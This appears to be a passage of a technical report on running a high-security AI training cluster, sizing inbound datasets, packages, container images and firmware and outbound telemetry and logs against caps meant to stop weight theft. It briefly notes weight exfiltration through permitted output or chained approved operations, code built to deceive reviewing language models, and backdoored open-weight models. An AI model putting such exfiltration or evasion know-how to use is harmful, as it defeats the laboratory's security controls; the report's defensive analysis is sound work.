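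A disk can also carry data out. One returned to the supplier for reuse has room for 20 copies of the example cluster's weights, and a cap on a network link would not stop that data from leaving. An operator who accepts disks therefore has to keep or destroy them all inside the boundary. For regular deliveries of video, that could mean hundreds of disks a year, which may justify paying for a faster one-way link.

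### Training tasks, ratings, conversations and evaluation sets

Later stages of training use much less data but need it more often. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning, for example, used the public task set Dolci-Think-RL-7B. Human raters also compare a model's answers, and a company may train on users' conversations with its products. Researchers bring in new evaluation sets to test the results.

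The figures below are assumptions for the example cluster. They are deliberately round and cover text only.

| Flow | One delivery | Frequency | Time at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 100,000 tasks at 10 KB, or 1 GB | Weekly | 8 seconds |
| Human ratings | 100,000 ratings at 100 bytes, or 10 MB | Daily | Under a second |
| User conversations | 10 million at 10 KB, or 100 GB | Daily | 13 minutes |
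| New evaluation set | 1,000 questions at 10 KB, or 10 MB | Weekly | Under a second |
| News articles | 1 million at 5 KB, or 5 GB | Daily | 40 seconds |

Together these flows average about 105 gigabytes a day, almost all of it user conversations. Even if every figure were ten times too low, the total would need only a tenth of a 1 Gb/s link. Evaluation suites can be larger than the single set in the table. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen and colleagues tested models on 127 tasks in nine languages. If each task had 1,000 questions of 1 kilobyte, the suite would total 127 megabytes.

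The table leaves out what some tasks need to run. A task in which a model must repair a program also needs a container image, which is a packaged file system with the program and all the software it depends on. The image can be many thousands of times larger than the task's text.

Ratings are the only flow here that depends on an outbound flow of similar frequency. If the raters work outside, the operator must first send them the model's answers. Two answers of 500 tokens for each of the 100,000 comparisons come to about 400 megabytes a day, or 40 times the volume of the ratings that come back. If the raters work inside the SL5 Network, the answers don't cross the outer boundary, but they still count towards the enclave's cap. User conversations don't require this outbound flow, because they take place on products that already run outside the research network. The operator can remove names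 and other personal details from the conversations before sending them in.

### Whether datasets can wait

A training run lasts for months and its data are usually old, so taking a few days to deliver a large dataset adds relatively little delay. The Stack v3 reflects public code as it stood in August 2025, and Hugging Face last updated the full collection in July 2026. Motif 3's newest data date from March 2026, five months before its developers published their report.

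Training can also start before the whole corpus arrives. *Think Twice* describes training in three phases, with 69 per cent of the tokens in the first and 5 per cent, about 40 billion tokens of carefully chosen text, in the last. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists late phases of 59 to 63 billion tokens each, which teach the smaller of its models to handle long documents. At four bytes per token, the text for any of these late phases is at most about 250 gigabytes, which would take just over half an hour to cross a 1 Gb/s link. A team can keep improving this text for weeks after the run begins.

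An operator can even deliver the text during training, as it is needed. *Agora* (2026) reports a public run in which participants' computers streamed 500 billion tokens over 40 days, or about 50 gigabytes a day. The software tracked how much of each piece of the dataset a computer had used and assigned a new piece before the old one ran out. If the example cluster used its 120 TB over 90 days, a link of about 125 megabits per second would be enough. The accelerators would then depend on the link, so the operator would want a reserve of text, which would be about 9 TB for a week.

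Three situations are more urgent. Fresh news is the least urgent of the three. A model that has to answer questions about today's events needs today's articles, but a search tool attached to the public product can fetch them without retraining. Within the research cluster, fresh text matters for narrower purposes, such as testing whether a model can forecast events it has not read about. A daily batch would be enough for most of this work. Common Crawl's monthly archive would be too slow, since the August crawl began on 7 August and came out on 24 August.

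Delay matters much more for feedback on a model that is still being tuned. Suppose a team improves a model in ten rounds, and in each round raters compare the latest answers during the day and the model trains on their ratings overnight. If the boundary delays the answers by half a day going out and the ratings by half a day coming in, each round takes two days, and the work takes 20 days instead of ten. A faster link would not help, because the ratings are only 10 megabytes. The team could have people rate answers inside the enclave, or train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, to give feedback there. The reward model still needs new human ratings now and then, because its predictions become less reliable as the tuned model changes.

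The most expensive case is a corpus fault discovered in the middle of a run. Such faults occur in published datasets. Fluent speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 found that the Bosnian part was mostly Serbian text. If the example cluster had to wait for a complete replacement corpus, its 100,000 accelerators would stand idle for 27 hours at 10 Gb/s or 11 days at 1 Gb/s. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, that would cost about $5 million or $53 million.

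Replacing the whole corpus should rarely be necessary, because developers divide corpora into separate files, or shards, and can replace one without touching the rest. *Think Twice* lists 806 shards of about a billion tokens each, with a digital fingerprint for each that lets staff check exactly which data the model has read. If one per cent of the example corpus is bad, the replacement is 1.2 TB and crosses in 16 minutes at 10 Gb/s. The run can probably continue on other text in the meantime. There is precedent for changing data partway through a run, as Motif 3's developers adjusted their data mixture throughout training and expanded it to 57 datasets.

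Keeping a stock of loosely filtered text inside the boundary also helps. If a filter let through too much rubbish or removed something useful, the team can correct the filter and rerun it on text that has already passed screening. Only data that never entered the cluster would need an urgent delivery. Dataset deliveries can therefore wait, as long as the operator keeps spare text inside and can send small corrections at short notice. Without the spare text, deliveries would become urgent when a fault is most expensive.

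### Data made inside the boundary

Some training data need not cross the boundary because a model inside the cluster can generate it. Mellum2's developers trained partly on synthetic code data, including explanations, reviews and translations between programming languages, and found that it can effectively complement real code. HPLT's researchers machine-translated high-quality English documents into languages with little text of their own. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe for training language models entirely on synthetic data.

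Synthetic data rarely replace outside material completely. They are often generated from human writing, as in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), and that writing has to enter the cluster first. If a model writes ten versions of every document, one inbound terabyte becomes ten terabytes of additional training text. Computing power then limits the volume of training text more than the link does. In 2024, RAND put the upper limit for the cost of running a stolen model at half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a trillion tokens would cost $5 million, and a small model could write them for much less.

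The enclave boundary limits where synthetic text can be generated. A trillion synthetic tokens take up about 4 TB, four times as much as the example cluster's weights. If a protected model generates them inside the Weight Enclave, they have to stay there, because any outbound data cap that let them out within a useful time would let the weights out sooner. Training can still use them because it takes place in the same enclave. Researchers who want to judge the text's quality from their desks will have to use samples, such as a thousand 5 KB documents, which total 5 MB. Alternatively, the operator can generate the text elsewhere in the SL5 Network, with a model that does not need the enclave's protection, and send it into the enclave like any other dataset.

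## Inbound code, packages and container images

A research job on the example cluster needs data and software, and the software changes much more often. The job usually starts from a container image that bundles the laboratory's own code with the third-party packages it calls. The cluster also needs drivers, which let the operating system control the accelerators, and firmware, which is software built into the hardware. Some jobs use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

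In the two-boundary design, researchers write their code inside the SL5 Network, so it crosses only the Weight Enclave boundary, and only when it has to run next to a protected model. In the single-boundary design, they write it outside, so every change has to cross the boundary. The frequencies below are working assumptions for the example cluster.

| Item | How often it moves | Boundary it crosses in the two-boundary design |
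|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own code and the images built from it | Many times a day | Weight Enclave |
| Third-party packages | Daily or weekly | Outer, then the Weight Enclave inside an approved image |
| Environments for coding agents | Weekly | Outer |
| Open-weight models | A few times a month | Outer |
| Drivers and firmware | Monthly or less | Both |

### Package mirrors

Most AI research code is written in Python and depends on packages from a public collection, the Python Package Index (PyPI). According to PyPI, its files totaled 21.0 TB in May 2024 and 43.6 TB at the start of August 2026, so the index grew by about 28 GB a day. The volume of new files must be somewhat higher, because developers also delete old ones. For example, one set of daily test builds of the TensorFlow library shrank by 243 GB between the two dates.

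An operator could copy the whole index. The first copy would take four days at 1 Gb/s, and a typical day's growth would take less than four minutes.

Screening is the harder part. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day (PyPI, 2025), and anyone can publish there. The SL5 Standard would require each file to wait in the staging area until it passed screening. Thiergart and colleagues warn that incoming code may contain material designed to deceive the language models that review it.

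A selective copy is much smaller. Posit, a software company that sells a package server for isolated networks, suggests 50 GB of storage for Python packages without deep learning and 500 GB or more with it (*Air-Gapped Package Manager*). Staff have to list every package they want, including dependencies.

Deep-learning packages take up so much space partly because the index keeps old releases and separate versions for different machines. The files of PyTorch, a library widely used to train models, total 271.4 GB. According to its documentation, Bandersnatch, a program that copies the index, can keep only the latest releases or leave out files for unwanted platforms. It can also block projects above a chosen size, but an AI laboratory would have to exempt PyTorch.

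The machines also need packages for their operating system, usually a version of Linux. Ubuntu's whole archive took up 3.6 TB in September 2025, according to Ubuntu, and Debian's *Mirror Size* gives 4.7 TB for Debian's archive. A cluster with one type of processor needs only part of an archive. Ubuntu's *repository disk space* estimates 625 GB for the 2024 release on standard server processors.

Updates are smaller still. In a log from Debian (2025), a mirror in Mexico City received 5.0 GB in one update. A mirror in Riga, which carried files for many more kinds of processor, received 2.1 GB in one Debian log and 11.4 GB in another.

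| Delivery | Volume | Time at 1 Gb/s | Time at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Python index | 43.6 TB | 4 days | 9.7 hours |
| Selected Python packages, with deep learning | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Full Debian archive | 4.7 TB | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Full Ubuntu archive | 3.6 TB | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| One Ubuntu release, one processor type | 625 GB | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| The largest of the three Debian updates | 11.4 GB | 91 seconds | 9 seconds |

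With a mirror inside the boundary, only one copy of each package has to cross, however many machines use it, and repeat downloads stay inside. The Python Package Index sent out 1.92 exabytes in 2025, about 44,000 times its present size, so nearly all of that traffic must have been repeat downloads.

### How air-gapped sites update their software

Classified computing centres have had to solve the same problem. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, created Spack, an open-source tool that builds scientific software from source code. Spack can fetch the code from a local mirror, so a centre can build software on machines with no internet access.

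Commercial package servers for air-gapped networks are updated in a similar way. With Posit's product, staff run a download program on a connected computer, copy the files to removable media and load them onto the isolated server. A second command checks that the copy is complete. Later downloads fetch only new or changed files. Posit recommends testing each new version of the server software on a separate offline machine before installing it on the one in use.

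Package deliveries can be infrequent. Anaconda, another supplier of scientific software, offers its air-gapped customers new packages once a month and lists of known vulnerabilities every day, according to Anaconda's *Frequently asked questions*. Connected customers get the lists hourly and can update their packages at any time. Anaconda asks for at least 2 TB of storage on an air-gapped server.

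Monthly deliveries would frustrate AI researchers, who may want a library within days of its release. The operator of the example cluster could deliver packages daily without straining the link. Posit's own package service typically gets new packages every business day.

Secure environments for sensitive data, such as Data Safe Haven from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, show how an operator might decide what to let in. Data Safe Haven's *Turing security configuration* lets researchers install any package from the Python index at its middle level of sensitivity, but only packages from an approved list at the next level up. Under the *Software approval policy*, staff vet this list to reduce the risk of malicious or unsound software. An SL5 laboratory faces much stronger attackers, so it would probably want an approved list as well, with a quick way for researchers to propose additions.

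### Image layers and daily builds

Researchers rarely install packages separately for each job. Instead, they build a container image once and run it on as many machines as they need. *Nix* (2026) describes how the build starts from a base layer, such as a complete Ubuntu system, and each modification adds another layer.

A finished container image layer never changes, so software can identify it by a fingerprint of its contents. On an ordinary network, the receiving machine checks which fingerprints it already has and fetches only the missing layers. A one-way link cannot carry the receiver's requests back, so the sender has to keep its own record of what it has delivered.

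The saving can be large because most of an image stays the same from one build to the next. *Seekable OCI* (2026) gives the contents of a typical image for a Python web service:

| Part of the image | Size |
|---|---|
| Operating system | 50–100 MB |
| Python and its standard tools | 100–200 MB |
| Third-party packages | 200 MB–2 GB |
| The developer's own code | Under 10 MB |

An image for AI training is usually larger because it includes the chip maker's libraries for calculation and for communication between accelerators. The example cluster assumes 10 GB per image. If its 1,000 researchers each make five builds a day and each build transfers the whole image, 50 TB crosses the boundary daily. Spread over eight hours, that requires a link of about 14 Gb/s. If each build transfers only 20 MB of changes, the daily total falls to 100 GB and the required link to about 28 Mb/s.

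The 20 MB figure applies when researchers change only the top of the stack. When a lower layer changes, every layer above it needs rebuilding too. If one build in 20 updates the third-party packages and produces a new 5 GB layer, those 250 builds add 1.25 TB a day, more than 12 times as much as all the small changes together. The operator can avoid most of this by having one team maintain a shared base image, so that each new 5 GB layer crosses the boundary only once.

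Sharing layers saves much less when the images have little in common. *CIR* (2026) tested a varied collection of images that took up 122 GB stored separately. Sharing identical layers reduced this by only 7 per cent, because even a small change to one file produces a different layer. Sharing identical files saved about 15 per cent, and sharing identical smaller chunks of data saved 20 per cent. The 500-fold saving in the example is much larger because it comes from successive builds of the same image.

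Researchers could send even less by submitting only their source code and building the image on the other side. If changes averaged 20 kilobytes of text, 5,000 a day would total 100 MB. This suits the single-boundary design, where build machines can sit inside with the package mirror. A Weight Enclave is a less suitable place to build, because build tools would add software and Thiergart and colleagues want the enclave to contain only the minimum necessary. Machines in the SL5 Network can build the image instead and send it into the enclave for testing and signing.

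Trimming images would also help. The image measured in *Seekable OCI* was 1.3 GB, but the program needed only about 80 MB of it to start. Some of the rest is needed later, but much of it, such as manual pages, is there only because nobody has removed it. In an enclave, reviewers also have to check every unused program, and an attacker might exploit any of them.

### Environments for coding agents

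Coding agents learn by working on real software, and each project needs its own set of packages. *daVinci-Env* (2026) follows the usual approach of having an agent write the build instructions for each task's environment. The agent puts the stable layers first so that it can fix a missing package without rebuilding the layers below it. A laboratory may therefore have thousands of images that few people ever look at, and *SWE-World* (2026) describes storing, managing and distributing such images as a significant burden.

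*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that the container images for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, take up 605 GB, or about 1.2 GB per task. Those for SWE-smith, a training collection in which many tasks share an image, take up 295 GB. The paper proposes a system that avoids storing full container images, which is a different method from removing duplicate layers. It reduced the two collections to 89 GB and 13.5 GB, and agents trained about as well with it as with containers.

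Image size also depends on who or what writes the build instructions. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) compared several automatic methods on 200 software projects and found average image sizes from 984 MB to 4.1 GB. The paper's own method built working environments for the most projects, 180 of the 200, but its images averaged 3.3 GB. This method often installed tools for compiling source code and seldom deleted leftover downloads.

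The example cluster takes in 100,000 new training tasks a week, which together contain only 1 GB of text. If they were all coding tasks, each with its own container image, the images together could easily be larger than the training corpus.

| Assumption for 100,000 tasks a week | Weekly volume | Time at 1 Gb/s | Time at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate 4.1 GB image for each task | 410 TB | 38 days | 3.8 days |
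| A separate 1.2 GB image for each task | 120 TB | 11 days | 27 hours |
| SWE-MiniSandbox's storage per SWE-bench task | 18 TB | 1.6 days | 4 hours |
| 100 tasks share each 1.2 GB image | 1.2 TB | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |

A 1 Gb/s link would fall further behind each week in the first two cases. Many training tasks are not about programming, so the real volume would probably be lower, but task environments are still one of the few kinds of software large enough to affect the choice of inbound link.

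The operator can also send the build instructions, a few kilobytes of text per task, and build the images inside from the package mirror. This works only if the mirror has the exact versions each project needs, and old projects often depend on old packages. Building environments automatically is already unreliable: in the comparison on 200 projects, the other methods produced between 111 and 171 working environments. Missing packages would cause further failures. For difficult projects, it may be easier to build and test the image outside and send it in complete.

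These images do not have to enter the Weight Enclave. A coding agent's model stays in the enclave, but its test programs can run on ordinary processors elsewhere in the SL5 Network, as can other experiments that AI models run.

### Drivers, firmware and open-weight models

Drivers and firmware are small compared with task environments. Suppose a monthly delivery contains a 500 MB driver and 1 GB of firmware. The 1.5 GB total takes 12 seconds to cross each boundary at 1 Gb/s. With eight accelerators per server, the example cluster has 12,500 servers, so installing both on all of them moves almost 19 TB, but this traffic stays on the internal network.

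Firmware is small, but other security protections depend on it, such as those that keep the host computer from reading an accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require accelerators in the enclave to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker has full control of the host. The signature gives no protection if someone has compromised the manufacturer, so the operator would want to test each version on a few machines first. This also reduces the risk that an ordinary fault stops the whole cluster.

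Open-weight models are larger, but a 1 Gb/s link can still carry them. A model with 1 trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB and crosses the link in 2.2 hours. Ten such models a month would use about 3 per cent of the link's capacity. Smaller models are often enough for filtering data or scoring answers, and one with 20 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 40 GB.

Researchers can also use open-weight models to try out methods before applying them to the laboratory's own models. Since anyone can download these models, their weights need no protection from theft. They may still be dangerous to import, because someone could have trained a model to behave badly when its input contains a particular phrase. Reviewers can read a package's source code, but they cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave. The operator would do best to run imported models in confined environments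 and not use them in security reviews of other incoming material.

### The signed-code rule

Approval is a bigger obstacle than volume for the laboratory's own code. The rule that only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave also covers the small programs that carry out individual operations on the accelerators. Some current training software generates these programs while a job is running. Engineers would instead have to produce them all in advance, and get new ones signed whenever a change to the model required them.

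The rule is meant to stop anyone from running a program that reads the weights and hides them in permitted output. Signing each program may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations to get data out. They suggest having firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger combined programs that reviewers have verified as a whole. They list as an open question whether such mechanisms can work for training and research.

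An approval delay that seems short to a security team can be long for a researcher. Suppose a researcher can change a program, run it and read the result in an hour, or eight times a day. A problem that takes 40 attempts then takes five working days. If every change waits two hours for approval, each attempt takes three hours and the problem takes 15 working days. If approval takes until the next day, it takes eight weeks.

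Human review at half an hour for each of the example cluster's 5,000 daily builds would also take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers. If only one build in ten had to run in the enclave, about 31 reviewers would be enough. Automatic review could approve routine changes much faster, but the reviewing software would become an attractive target, because anyone who could make it wrongly approve a change could get code into the enclave.

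Researchers can avoid some reviews by putting the choices they change most often into a settings file. A signed training program can read the learning rate or the mixture of datasets from the file, and a simple checker can confirm that each value is in an approved range. Researchers can also submit ten variants of an experiment for one review. Both methods work best when researchers know in advance what they want to vary. If the settings become flexible enough to express almost any experiment, they amount to a programming language, and the checker can no longer show that they are safe.

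### Experiments outside the enclave

The main reply to this objection is that most experiments don't need a protected model. Thiergart and colleagues allow lower-risk models to run outside the enclave. Researchers can try out ideas on those models, much as they can debug code against a stand-in, and submit only the version that works.

This seems right for a lot of research, including early tests of new training methods and most work on tools. But experiments outside the enclave need accelerators there, so the operator of the example cluster would have to move some of the 100,000 into the wider network. Relying more on outside experiments would leave less computing power for the protected models.

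Some research has to use the protected weights. A researcher cannot learn how the strongest model represents a concept, or why it behaves deceptively in a certain test, by studying a weaker model that does neither. Safety research may suffer more than other research, because the models whose behaviour is most important to study are under the strictest controls.

Researchers also have to run larger tests, because a change that helps a model with 1 billion weights may do nothing for one with 2 trillion. The operator sets a capability threshold above which models need protection, and a model could cross it during training. If that happened outside the enclave, the operator would have to move the run inside and account for every copy left behind. A cautious operator would therefore start any large run inside, which would put more of the research under the signed-code rule.

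The rule is most expensive when a fault in the code stops a large training run. At the assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $200,000 an hour while engineers wait for approval of a fix. In the meantime, the run can continue on an earlier signed version if one still works. If the fault was present from the start or appears only at full scale, there is no such version, so the operator needs reviewers on call who can test and sign a small change at any hour.

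## Outbound metrics, machine telemetry and logs

Engineers can't fix a stopped training run until they know why it stopped, and the evidence is on machines inside the boundary. Those machines write records constantly, and every byte that leaves counts towards the outbound cap, so the operator has to decide which records people outside need.

These records, like other daily research traffic, cross the Weight Enclave boundary in one design and the single boundary in the other, so the volumes below apply to both designs.

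### Who reads the records

"Monitoring" covers at least five kinds of record. Training metrics describe how well a model is learning. They include the loss (a measure of the model's error), the size of the gradient (the correction that each training step calculates for the weights) and the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights). Machine telemetry consists of regular hardware readings, such as temperature, power, memory errors and network counters. Text logs are messages that programs write as they run. Performance traces show when each operation started and finished. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed.

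| Record | Who reads it | What they decide | Do they need the raw record outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training metrics | Researchers | Whether to continue, stop or change a run | Usually, and it is small |
| Machine telemetry | Operations staff | Which machines to repair or replace | No, alerts and summaries are normally enough |
| Text logs | Engineers on a failed job | What went wrong and how to fix it | A few relevant lines, if someone can find them |
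| Performance traces | Engineers who speed up the software | Which operations to improve | No, a summary or a short sample is enough |
| Crash dumps | Engineers who debug software and hardware | Which component failed | No, and exporting it is dangerous |

Some of these decisions don't need anyone outside the boundary. Software inside it can spot a server with repeated memory errors, take it out of service and send a one-line notice. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says operators need signals about health, capacity and failures, but not model weights, keys or decrypted intermediate data. It recommends leaving content logging off by default.

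### From 69 megabytes to 14 terabytes a day

Suppose each reading takes 16 bytes, eight for the time and eight for the value. The daily volume is then:

bytes per day = number of metrics × readings of each per day × 16

If the cluster records a metric every 10 seconds, it takes 8,640 readings a day, so 500 metrics produce 69 MB a day. Researchers may also want metrics for each of the model's layers, the stages that data pass through in turn, because these can show which part of the model is becoming unstable. The largest run on the example cluster has an assumed 100,000 of these per-layer metrics.

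| What the cluster records | Readings per second | Volume per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 training metrics, every 10 seconds | 50 | 69 MB | 800 bytes per second |
| 100,000 per-layer metrics, every 10 seconds | 10,000 | 14 GB | 160 KB per second |
| 100 counters on each of 100,000 accelerators, every second | 10 million | 14 TB | 160 MB per second |

All three rows are monitoring data, but the raw telemetry in the last row is 200,000 times the volume of the 500 metrics in the first. One day of raw telemetry is about 14 times the size of the weights. A thief who could use the full capacity of a link sized for raw telemetry would have the weights in under two hours, compared with about 40 years on a link sized for the 500 metrics.

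The first row covers only one run. Another 100 runs reporting 500 metrics each would add 6.9 GB a day. Each set of 500 values shares the same time, so it needs only one timestamp, and four bytes can hold a value to about seven significant figures. Using this format would cut the daily volume to 17 MB per run, or 1.7 GB for the 100 runs, and a researcher would be unlikely to notice the lost precision.

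### Telemetry from real machines

Supercomputers often take readings less frequently than the example assumes. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes readings every five seconds on the US supercomputer Polaris. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports 10-second intervals on Perlmutter, another US machine, which has 1,792 servers with four accelerators each. At those intervals, the example cluster's 100 counters would produce 2.8 TB or 1.4 TB a day, both still more than the weights.

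The monitoring tool in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) stores about 1.5 GB a day for each server on a university cluster, compared with the 1.1 GB assumed in the example for each server of eight accelerators. The university's servers may have four accelerators each, like the one used to time the tool. If so, the tool stores almost three times as much per accelerator as assumed in the example, which would come to about 38 TB a day on the example cluster.

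The national computing centre at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which ran the supercomputers Summit and Frontier, collected 4.2 to 4.5 TB of operational data a day, according to *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* by Shin, Osborne and colleagues. The storage system accounted for about 3.3 TB of this, the computers' power and temperature readings for 537 GB, and system messages for less than 9 GB. By comparison, the example's 14 TB is high but not absurd for a cluster with 100,000 accelerators. An operator with modest needs might collect only 1 or 2 TB.

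### Logs and traces from AI training

*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failed training jobs on a large cloud company's platform. On average, a job used 941 accelerators and left a log of 16.92 GB, or about 18 MB per accelerator. At that rate, a job on the whole example cluster would leave a log of 1.8 TB. This is a rough estimate because a log also grows with the length of the job. According to the same paper, a large job can write several terabytes a day.

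OpenAI processes far more logs, over 9 petabytes a day, according to CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study that an OpenAI employee presented at a conference in November 2025. Sending 9 petabytes a day across a boundary would take a link of more than 800 Gb/s.

This figure is imperfect evidence about research because it includes the logs of ChatGPT and other products, and some programs were sending their logs to two places at once. CNCF also promotes the open-source software in the case study. Even if research accounted for only one per cent of the total, its logs would come to 90 TB a day, or 90 copies of the example cluster's weights.

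Performance traces can be larger still. *EROICA* (2025) puts detailed tracing at about 100 MB per second for each accelerator and calls this untenable for a job with 10,000 of them. The same rate would produce 10 TB per second on the example cluster. *Flare* (2025) reports a trace of 5.5 GB for a single training step on 512 accelerators. If that file covers all 512, the trace of one step on the example cluster would be about 1.1 TB, slightly more than the weights.

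Engineers rarely need a continuous trace, however, because training repeats much the same operations at every step. *Herschel* (2026), which concerns inference, typically limits tracing to 30 seconds. A trace of that length produces about 280 MB at the highest rate measured for its detailed profiler. *Flare* instead records only a small set of important operations, such as large matrix multiplications and communication between accelerators.

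### How much compression saves

Telemetry compresses well because a reading is often close to the one before it. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (Suman, Chu and Iosup, 2026) cites a rate of 460,000 readings a second for Summit, which took up about 1 MB per second after lossless compression. At 16 bytes a reading, the uncompressed data would have been 7.4 MB per second, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The review also gives a total of 8.5 TB a year, which implies a ratio of about 27 to 1, so the two figures do not match.

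At these ratios, compression would shrink the example cluster's 14 TB a day to between 0.5 and 1.9 TB. With compression alone, the daily export would still be about as large as the weights.

Compression shrank the trace in *Flare* from 5.5 GB to 451 MB, a ratio of 12 to 1. Jiang and colleagues give no ratio for text logs, but a similar one seems plausible because training logs repeat the same messages many times. Compression also makes the cap a little more effective, because it shrinks legitimate traffic more than stolen weights, which at 4 bits each probably have much less repetition left to remove.

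### Keeping the full record inside

The operator can avoid most of this traffic by storing the full records inside the boundary and sending out only what people read. Conventional supercomputers often send their telemetry to a database outside the machine, as Polaris does. An isolated cluster would need its telemetry database in the same zone as the accelerators.

Storage is cheap enough for this. Thirty days of the example cluster's telemetry comes to 415 TB, or about 56 TB when compressed at 7 to 1, which fits on three 20 TB disks. Oak Ridge keeps its bulkiest data in quickly searchable systems for days, in slower storage for five years and on tape indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues report that a failed server typically becomes inaccessible, along with any logs on it, which is another reason to copy logs to the store continuously.

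With the raw readings safely stored, software can reduce the outbound telemetry in four steps:

1. **Summarise over time.** For each counter on each accelerator, the software replaces a minute's 60 readings with the lowest, average and highest. The 14 TB becomes 690 GB. A one-second power spike still shows up in the highest value, but nobody can tell whether it came before or after a drop in speed in the same minute.
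2. **Combine the accelerators.** The software calculates five figures for the whole cluster, such as the average and the extremes, for each of the 100 counters every minute. This takes 12 MB a day. The reader can no longer see which accelerator is responsible for an unusual value.
3. **Send alerts when a reading crosses a threshold.** A thousand alerts of 1 KB each add 1 MB a day and restore the names of the affected machines. They miss any fault that leaves every reading within its limits.
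4. **Send a full sample.** The complete readings from 10 accelerators, chosen at random, add 1.4 GB a day. They let engineers check whether the summaries are sensible. A fault on a single accelerator has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample.

Threshold alerts can miss hardware that fails completely. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) explains that an accelerator can disappear from the telemetry while the others in the same server continue to report normal values. A threshold on temperature or power then has no reading to check, so the software must also send an alert when expected readings are missing.

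An operator can also export a misleading metric. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* found that a popular measure of how busy an accelerator is may greatly overestimate the share of its processors in use. Someone who receives only this measure can't notice the discrepancy, because that requires comparing it with other counters in the full telemetry.

People must study the raw data before they can choose good summaries. Oak Ridge refines roughly 1 TB a day of its largest class of data into about 10 MB of finished results, a reduction of 100,000 to 1. But Shin and colleagues report that exploring the raw streams was the main bottleneck and sometimes involved terabytes of poorly documented readings. An isolated operator could do this exploration outside the Weight Enclave, on identical machines that run less sensitive models. The summaries would then need only small corrections for the enclave.

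### Reducing logs and traces

Text logs are harder to reduce because nobody knows beforehand which line will matter. One common method keeps only the messages that the program labels as errors. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 failures by marking the lines that pointed to the cause. Only 54.8 per cent of those lines had the error label, so the filter would have discarded almost half of them. Another 13.6 per cent were ordinary information messages and 8.5 per cent were debugging messages, which operators usually discard first.

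Keeping only rare messages works little better. In the same sample, 57.9 per cent of the useful lines were among the rarest quarter of messages, but 16.3 per cent were among the most common quarter. Random sampling tends to lose the rare messages instead. If the software keeps one line in 100, a message that appears only once has a 99 per cent chance of being lost. OpenAI samples its log lines according to adjustable rules, although CNCF's case study also calls lost logs unacceptable in AI research.

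Comparing logs works better because much of a training job repeats. The system in *L4* first removes messages that also appear often in successful jobs with the same settings. It then compares servers, which should all be doing nearly the same work, and looks for steps at which the pattern of messages changes. In tests it scored 87.3 per cent at picking out the useful lines, on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. It ranked the faulty server among its top five candidates 80 per cent of the time.

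Such a system could run inside the boundary and send out an excerpt for each failure, so the volume depends on the failure rate. Jiang and colleagues cite 466 failures in 54 days when Meta trained a Llama model on 16,384 accelerators. If failures rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, the example cluster would have about 53 a day. At 10 MB each, enough for 100,000 lines of 100 bytes, the excerpts would total about 530 MB a day.

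*ARGUS* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for traces on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. A program on each server condenses the record of operations into summaries of a few kilobytes, while a separate store keeps the complete traces. Even summaries this small would total 180 GB a day if each of the example cluster's 12,500 servers sent 10 KB a minute. The operator would have to combine them again inside the zone and send details only for the slowest machines.

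*A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) distinguishes timing traces from full traces, which also copy the tensors (blocks of numbers) that accelerators exchange. Full traces can contain parts of the model or of its training updates, so they should stay inside the cluster. Timing traces contain no tensors and cannot be used to rebuild the weights, but they are detailed enough to replay the structure of a training run. On a company network, they could therefore reveal how the laboratory trains its models.

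### When the cause is in a record nobody sent

The hardest case is a failure that nobody anticipated. Suppose the loss on the largest run suddenly rises and does not recover. The 500 training metrics show when this happened, but the telemetry summaries look normal and no alerts fired. The cause is an accelerator that occasionally returns wrong results without reporting an error. The evidence is in the per-layer metrics, which the operator decided not to export.

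If the full record is still inside the cluster, engineers can search it without moving it. They could use a signed program that accepts only a few settings, such as the counter, the machine and the time, and returns at most 1 MB per search, so forty searches would send out no more than 40 MB. The program has to be ready before a failure, because a new one would need testing and signing first.

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, engineers could diagnose 53.9 per cent of failures from logs alone. Another 36.0 per cent required both logs and other records, such as network losses or disk speeds, and logs did not help with the remaining 10.1 per cent. An operator who exported only log excerpts would therefore leave engineers without enough evidence in almost half of the cases, even if the excerpts contained every useful line.

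About a fifth of the failures in the study happened before training had properly started, often because of incompatible software or wrong settings. Engineers can usually reproduce these failures with a small stand-in model outside the enclave, where they are easier to study.

Storage inside the boundary cannot supply detail that was never recorded. To get it, engineers have to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeat part of the run with more recording switched on. Recording timing traces slowed training by less than 4 per cent in the tests in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* on 8 to 64 accelerators. Full traces slow it more, and the paper's system uses them only for selected problems. An intermittent hardware fault may not reappear, in which case the engineers learn little from the repeat.

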